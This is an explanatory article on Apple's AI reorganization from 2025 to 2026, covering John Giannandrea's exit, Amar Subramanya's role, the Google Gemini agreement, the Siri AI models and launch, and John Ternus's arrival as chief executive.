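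Money was one obvious cause of the departures. Meta was also hiring from OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, so trouble inside Apple cannot fully explain them. Pang left Meta for OpenAI after about seven months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*.

The talk of outside models had hurt morale among Apple's researchers because it implied that Apple might not use their work. They had received only praise for that work until Apple announced the Siri delay, according to The Information's account in 9to5Mac's *Apple almost open-sourced its AI models, here’s why it didn’t*.

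Pang's team had wanted to release several of its models as open source, to show its progress and get help from outside researchers. Federighi refused in an email to Pang. He reportedly worried that the public would see how much quality the models lost when Apple shrank them to fit on an iPhone and conclude that the company was making too many compromises. So Federighi could already overrule the models team, although it still formally reported to Giannandrea.

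### Apple's statement of December 1

On December 1, Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down, would serve as an adviser and would retire in the spring of 2026. The announcement surprised few people because Bloomberg had reported in the autumn that Apple was looking for a new AI chief, according to 9to5Mac. His last week at Apple was in April, according to iDrop News' *The Long Goodbye*.

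Apple gave no reason for the change. It accurately listed what Giannandrea's team was "currently responsible for", but did not point out that Siri and robotics were missing from the list. Cook thanked Giannandrea for "building and advancing our AI work". In the same quotation, he called Federighi "instrumental in driving our AI efforts", including the work on personalized Siri, which Cook promised for the next year.

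Subramanya became vice president of AI, reporting to Federighi, and took charge of foundation models, machine learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. The rest of Giannandrea's organization went to Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, and Cue, the head of services, to put its teams closer to similar ones.

Apple didn't say which parts of the organization went to Cue and which to Khan. If Subramanya's areas are removed from the list of the team's current duties, search and infrastructure remain. The Decoder's *Apple's head of AI resigns after Siri problems* named the same two. AppleInsider expected Cue to get search and knowledge. A commentator in *John Giannandrea Leaving Apple*, a post on Tsai's blog, guessed that infrastructure would go to Khan because it fitted badly in a software group. Both guesses are reasonable, since Cue runs Apple's online services and Khan runs its operations.

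The table shows who was responsible for each function. "Early 2025" means before the March move, and a dash means the function did not yet exist or its head in 2018 is unclear.

| Function | 2018 | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Federighi, then Giannandrea | Giannandrea | Rockwell, under Federighi |
| Machine learning research | Giannandrea | Giannandrea | Subramanya, under Federighi |
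| Foundation models | – | Giannandrea | Subramanya, under Federighi |
| AI safety and evaluation | – | Giannandrea | Subramanya, under Federighi |
| Search and knowledge | – | Giannandrea | Probably Cue |
| AI infrastructure | – | Giannandrea | Probably Khan |
| Robotics | – | Giannandrea | Ternus |

Subramanya is a vice president, one level below Giannandrea, who was a senior vice president reporting to Cook and had "strategy" in his title. Subramanya also does not run Siri, the product on which customers judge Apple's AI. The many headlines that called him the new head of Apple's AI therefore overstated his job, as did Smith (2025), who wrote in *Meet Amar Subramanya, the 46-year-old Google and Microsoft veteran* that Apple was handing him the keys to its AI strategy.

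He inherited most of what Giannandrea still ran at the end of 2025, but only part of what Giannandrea had run at the start of the year. Bloomberg's report, as published by Deccan Chronicle, said Apple would not replace Giannandrea. Federighi gained the most, and *Apple rocked by executive departures, with chip chief at risk of leaving* (Gurman, 2025) called him the company's "de facto AI chief".

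### Subramanya's record

Subramanya studied electronics at Bangalore University and completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of Washington in 2009. He worked on semi-supervised learning, which trains a system on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. He and Partha Pratim Talukdar wrote a book on the graph-based version, in which the software links similar examples and spreads the known labels along the links. He also published on speech and on language processing, according to Smith.

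He then spent 16 years at Google, rising from staff research scientist to vice president of engineering. He was a vice president for more than five years, according to Neowin's *Four months after Google exit, Microsoft AI CVP Amar Subramanya defects*, and finished as head of engineering for the Gemini assistant.

In July 2025 he became a corporate vice president at Microsoft, the most prominent of 24 people it had hired from Google's DeepMind laboratory in six months (Kanchwala, 2025, *Microsoft Hires 24 AI Executives From Google's DeepMind Team*). He worked on the models behind Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. He praised the company's culture as "low-ego yet bursting with ambition" and left after four or five months.

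Apple emphasized Amar Subramanya's experience of integrating research "into products and features", which critics said Giannandrea's group did badly. His work on Google's assistant is good evidence of that experience. His time at Microsoft was too short to add much. Like Giannandrea, he had made his reputation at Google before joining Apple, but he had the advantage of a boss who also ran the operating systems.

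### A return to the old structure

In a late April 2025 newsletter, summarized in Thurrott's *Apple Breaks Up with AI*, Gurman argued that Apple was returning to the way it had organized AI before hiring Giannandrea, with the work spread among its software, hardware and services groups. He thought the breakup reflected "a lack of faith in its ability to develop products" (quoted in Elmer-DeWitt's *Mark Gurman*).

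AppleInsider saw less of a break, arguing in December that the AI strategy had not "changed one bit", that Apple still meant to run AI on the device where possible, and that the reorganization had simply let the AI team concentrate on its models. It took the structure's survival after Giannandrea's departure as a sign that Apple would have adopted it whether he stayed or not.

Gurman's reading fits the organization chart better. Siri went back to the executive who had it in 2018, robotics went to hardware, and search probably went to services. The December announcement also removed search and infrastructure from the central group and abolished the post at its head. Apple did not fully return to its earlier structure, though. It kept its model builders and researchers together under Subramanya, and it had no comparable team working on large language models before 2018.

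AppleInsider was right that Apple still preferred to run models on the phone, and Federighi's refusal to publish them showed how committed he was to that. But Apple had dropped its rule against building outside models into its products, and by December it planned to rely on Google's for the new Siri. MacRumors, summarizing a later report in The Information, described that reliance as a significant change of approach under Federighi. The narrower focus could still have been a judgment on Giannandrea. AppleInsider itself allowed that Apple might have been punishing a failure, trying to meet new deadlines, or both. Bloomberg reported that Cook had lost confidence in him, so both motives most likely played a part.

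## Siri AI and Apple's new AI leadership in 2026

On January 12, 2026, six weeks after Apple announced Subramanya's appointment, Apple and Google confirmed a multi-year agreement to base the next Apple Foundation Models on "Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In their joint statement, the companies promised a more personalized Siri that year (Google, 2026). Apple presented the new assistant, Siri AI, in June and released it in the autumn. By November Apple had a new chief executive, John Ternus, who was reportedly unhappy with how slowly the company was moving.

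### The agreement with Google

The companies wrote that Apple had chosen Google's technology after "careful evaluation" because it was the most capable basis for Apple's own models. Independent tests make that claim plausible. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* compared Apple's earlier server model with published scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found Google's model 16.7% to 22.8% ahead. The researchers did not know what kind of prompts had produced Google's scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

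Apple and Google did not disclose the price of their AI deal. The commonly cited figure of about $1 billion a year comes from Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), which repeated Bloomberg's late-2025 report on what Apple planned to pay.

Subramanya had run engineering for Google's Gemini assistant, but he was probably not responsible for the deal, because Apple and Google were already completing it around the time he was hired. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026), citing The Information, put Federighi at the center of the move to outside models.

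### How Google's technology enters Apple's models

Siri AI is Apple's own assistant, and it runs on models that Apple made with Google's help. Many reports describe it as "built on Gemini", while Federighi has said that Apple uses none of Google's assistant. Both can be true because Google uses the name Gemini for a family of models and for the assistant that runs on them. AppleInsider complained in January that early reports had wrongly treated the deal as Apple giving up Siri for Gemini. It added that Google had confirmed it would not get Apple users' data.

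In June Apple described five new models, which it said it had "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

| Model | Where it runs | Size | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters | General features |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Not given | Most server requests |
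| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Not given | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips, in Google Cloud | Not given | Complex reasoning, using software tools |

Apple trained the five models on Google's AI chips, starting from what it called a common initial foundation. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* explained that the server models are not Gemini models. Apple trained them on its own data by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and then refined them with data from Google's most advanced models. If so, Gemini would have served mainly as a teacher. Apple used a similar method in 2024, when it trained its small model to imitate a larger one.

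The words "based on" in the January statement could also mean that Apple took a Gemini model and trained it further. Apple's article does not rule this out, because it does not identify the common foundation. For AFM 3 Cloud, the teacher explanation fits better, since Apple described that model as an improved version of a design it had introduced in 2025, before the agreement. Apple gave no details of AFM 3 Cloud Pro's design, but it is the only one of the five models that runs on Google's premises, so if any of them is close to being a Gemini model, it is probably this one.

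Running that model in Google Cloud also changed Private Cloud Compute, which Apple had designed around its own chips. Apple said it had kept the same privacy guarantees on the Nvidia hardware. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) cites a report dated June 25, 2026 by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined some of the system's controls. But the examination covered the year to April 30, before Apple had released Siri AI even to developers, so it is weak evidence about the service that customers now use.

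The more original engineering is in the on-device model. A phone normally has to hold a whole language model in its working memory, which is fast but scarce. Apple offers the 20-billion-parameter model on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, the M5 version of the Vision Pro, and recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. If Apple compressed it as tightly as its 2024 model, it would need about 9 gigabytes. So Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, which also holds photos and apps. When a request arrives, a small part of the model chooses which groups of parameters, called experts, the task needs. The device loads those into memory alongside others that are always active, and changes the selection from time to time as the model writes the answer. With the same compression, the active part would need at most about 2 gigabytes.

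Large server models change experts for every word, but flash storage is too slow for that, so Apple's model chooses its experts for the whole request.

### What Siri AI does

Apple (2026) presented Siri AI on June 8 as "an entirely new version of Siri". Its main abilities, which Apple had promised two years earlier, are searching the user's own data, understanding what is on the screen, and acting inside apps. A user can ask for the restaurant a friend recommended in a message or a hotel confirmation number from an old email. Someone who gets a text about a potluck can discuss what to bring with Siri and then add a recipe to Notes.

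A component called the system orchestrator connects the language models to the rest of the device. It can search the user's data through the Spotlight index and, judging by the name, find actions in apps through the App Toolbox. Both work entirely on the device, so Siri can look for an email without sending the whole mailbox to a server. Apple said it had completely rebuilt Siri, which matches Federighi's 2025 promise to extend the second of Apple's two architectures across the whole assistant. The rebuild should have removed the join between old and new code, where the earlier version kept breaking.

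Siri AI is also a chatbot, a kind of assistant Apple's executives had resisted for years. It answers questions using information from the web, takes follow-up questions, and has its own app that saves conversations and syncs them across a user's devices.

Apple published little about how well the assistant works. In its June article on the models, it reported that listeners rated the new voice 4.15 out of 5 and the old one 3.87. Graders preferred the new dictation in 44.7% of comparisons and the old in 17.6%. Apple gave no figure for how often Siri completes multi-step requests, which had been the weakness of the version it delayed in 2025.

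Siri AI launched as a beta, at first only in English, and added more languages on October 26. It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, so people who bought a phone in 2024 for the promised Siri can use it, about two years late. They don't get the new voices or better dictation, which need the larger on-device model.

Apple said in June that iPhone and iPad users in the European Union would not get Siri AI at first, though Mac users there could use it. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. It also held Siri AI back in China while it worked through regulatory requirements.

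Siri still had gaps in November. *Apple's New CEO Isn't Satisfied With Siri's AI Progress* (Quintet, 2026) summarized a Bloomberg newsletter in which Mark Gurman reported that Apple was preparing iOS 27.3, an update that would let Siri organize browser tabs, edit messages and perform several actions in Photos. These abilities could reach Apple's own apps as early as December, and deeper control of other companies' apps might follow in spring 2027. Acting inside apps was thus the least complete of the abilities Apple had promised in 2024.

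Quintet called Siri AI "woefully underpowered" compared with Meta's Muse and Grok Bot, but he offered no tests. Muse is also an agent, an assistant built to carry out longer tasks by itself. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between products, but it doesn't show whether Apple delivered what it promised.

### Departures and a new chief executive

Apple kept losing AI staff in 2026. In January at least four more researchers and a senior Siri executive left within a few weeks, according to MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Subramanya had been at Apple for less than two months, so these departures are weak evidence of how well he manages. The Google agreement may have contributed, since talk of using outside models had already hurt morale in 2025, but nobody has shown that it did.

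Pay also remained an obstacle. heise online's *Federighi and Apple's AI Ambitions* reported that Federighi refused to pay AI specialists more than Apple's own executives, although such salaries had become normal in the industry. That may be a reasonable way to keep peace inside a company, but it left Apple poorly placed to compete with Meta's offers.

Giannandrea left Apple in April 2026, as planned, although some later articles date his departure to the end of 2025, when he gave up his post.

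On April 20, Apple named Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, to succeed Tim Cook as chief executive from September 1 (Smith, 2026, *Meet John Ternus, the 51-year-old former swimming champ*). Ternus already had some experience running AI work, because Apple had given him Giannandrea's robotics unit a year earlier.

Job cuts began shortly before he took over. In August, Apple laid off about 100 people from the Vision Pro headset group and another 100 from Siri and software, according to a Bloomberg report cited in MacRumors' *Apple Guts Vision Pro Gaming and Immersive Video Teams, Trims Siri Staff* (2026). Moneycontrol's *Apple Layoffs* (2026) reported that Apple acknowledged reorganizing some teams, and linked the Siri changes to the assistant's coming AI version.

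Ternus then set out to make the whole company faster and leaner. According to a late-September Bloomberg report summarized in MacTechNews' *Ternus baut Apple um*, he wanted to loosen Apple's habit of releasing products every spring and autumn, and release them when they were ready. Critics had asked Apple for something similar for its online services since at least 2016.

### Subramanya's models and their safety tests

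Subramanya is responsible for Apple's models and their safety testing, so the June article is the best public record of his group's work. But it is a poor guide to his own contribution, because Apple published it about six months after he arrived and must have started work on the models before he joined.

The models improved a great deal by Apple's own measure. Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7% of prompts and the 2025 server model's on 8.7%. The small device model improved less, with graders preferring its answers on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. Overall satisfaction with AFM 3 Cloud Pro was about 10% higher than with AFM 3 Cloud.

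These results can't show how much of the gain came from Google, since Apple also greatly increased its own training and changed its designs. Apple also compared its models only with each other, whereas in 2024 it had compared them with those of OpenAI and other companies. It deferred its benchmarks to a later technical report.

Apple listed four safety principles: to give users tools that meet specific needs, to represent them fairly and avoid stereotypes, to look for possible misuse at each stage of design, and to protect privacy. Apple said it gives developers a list of sensitive subjects that the models should handle with care, trains the models to respect those limits in several languages, and adds separate guardrail models for particular languages. Human testers, with help from native speakers, then try to provoke harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming.

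Apple said its latest models showed "significant progress" in these areas but gave no numbers, so readers cannot tell how often the models produced harmful answers or whether they did so less often than earlier models. The article also has no results on dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. It does not include a frontier safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would lead a company to add safeguards or hold back a model.

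Such frameworks matter most for the strongest models, and Apple has not shown that its own are among them. Apple more urgently needs tests of how its models behave when they act for users. Apple (2026) announced that its Passwords app can now visit websites, sign in and replace weak passwords for the user. A mistake could lock someone out of an account, which is much worse than a poorly written summary. The same announcement included one concrete safeguard, a hidden watermark in images that people make or edit with Apple's AI.

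### Ternus, Federighi and the November reports

On November 8 Gurman reported that Ternus had met Federighi privately and told him to speed up Apple's software plans. According to a fuller summary in German by Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, Ternus wanted Apple to go well beyond the improvements that Siri plainly needed, and was frustrated that the company treated AI less urgently than its competitors did. The newsletter described Federighi as a skeptic who worried about privacy, security, jobs and the effects of AI on society. It said he planned only 12 to 18 months ahead, while the hardware groups planned several years ahead, and that he often argued until the other side gave up.

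Several outlets carried this story, but they all relied on the same newsletter, so they don't corroborate one another. Parts of it are consistent with other evidence. In June, TechCabal's *From Siri AI to iOS27* (2026) reported that Federighi had publicly called privacy in AI "non-negotiable". According to heise online, he had also long disliked features that might give a different result each time, and changed his mind about AI only after trying ChatGPT himself. But he had shipped the new Siri, which Giannandrea had not managed to do. Federighi now faced much the same complaint that former employees had made about Giannandrea's managers, that they lacked urgency.

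AppleInsider argued on the same day that, despite the reported quarrels, Apple still seemed to be following the strategy Giannandrea had set nearly a decade earlier. It had previously cited the iPhone 17 Pro's chips and cooling system as evidence that his approach would succeed. The new models support this view in one respect, since Apple put a 20-billion-parameter model on its devices when it could have sent more work to servers, and kept its privacy rules for the servers it does use.

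But Apple now depends on another company's models to make its own, and runs its strongest model in that company's data centers. Giannandrea's group was responsible for building Apple's models when engineers could not put outside models into products. AppleInsider is right about where Apple prefers to run AI, but much less accurate about how Apple makes its models. Ternus reportedly complained about speed and ambition, so he could press Federighi hard while keeping Giannandrea's preference for running AI on the device.

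By late November, employees had yet to notice much difference from Apple's effort to spread big releases through the year, according to MacRumors' *Gurman* (2026), which again cited Gurman's newsletter. MacTechNews' *Gurman über Siri-Entlassungen und Probleme hinter den Kulissen* reported that the software group still assigned its work to fixed release windows labeled A to G. Apple had, however, changed the schedule for its 2027 operating systems to give engineers more time to write code and explore features, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO Ternus adjusts iOS 28, macOS 28 development timelines* (2026).

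Gurman also reported that recent Siri layoffs affected people who maintained the assistant's older systems but not those working on the newer AI. If Apple has rebuilt all of Siri, it needs fewer people to maintain the old code, so the cuts are poor evidence that the company is putting less effort into AI.

The new leadership may soon change. Mike Rockwell "continues to seriously consider stepping down" as head of Siri engineering and could leave Apple in 2027, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026), which quoted Gurman. Rockwell had reportedly been considering it since at least April, before Siri AI was announced, so Ternus's impatience cannot be the original reason.

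Rechsteiner wrote that Apple would probably divide Rockwell's duties between Subramanya and Sebastien Marineau, who works under Federighi and whom some at Apple regard as a possible successor to Federighi. MacRumors interpreted the same report to mean that one of the two would take over. If Subramanya gets even part of Siri, he will oversee both Apple's models and at least some of the assistant that uses them, as Giannandrea did until March 2025.
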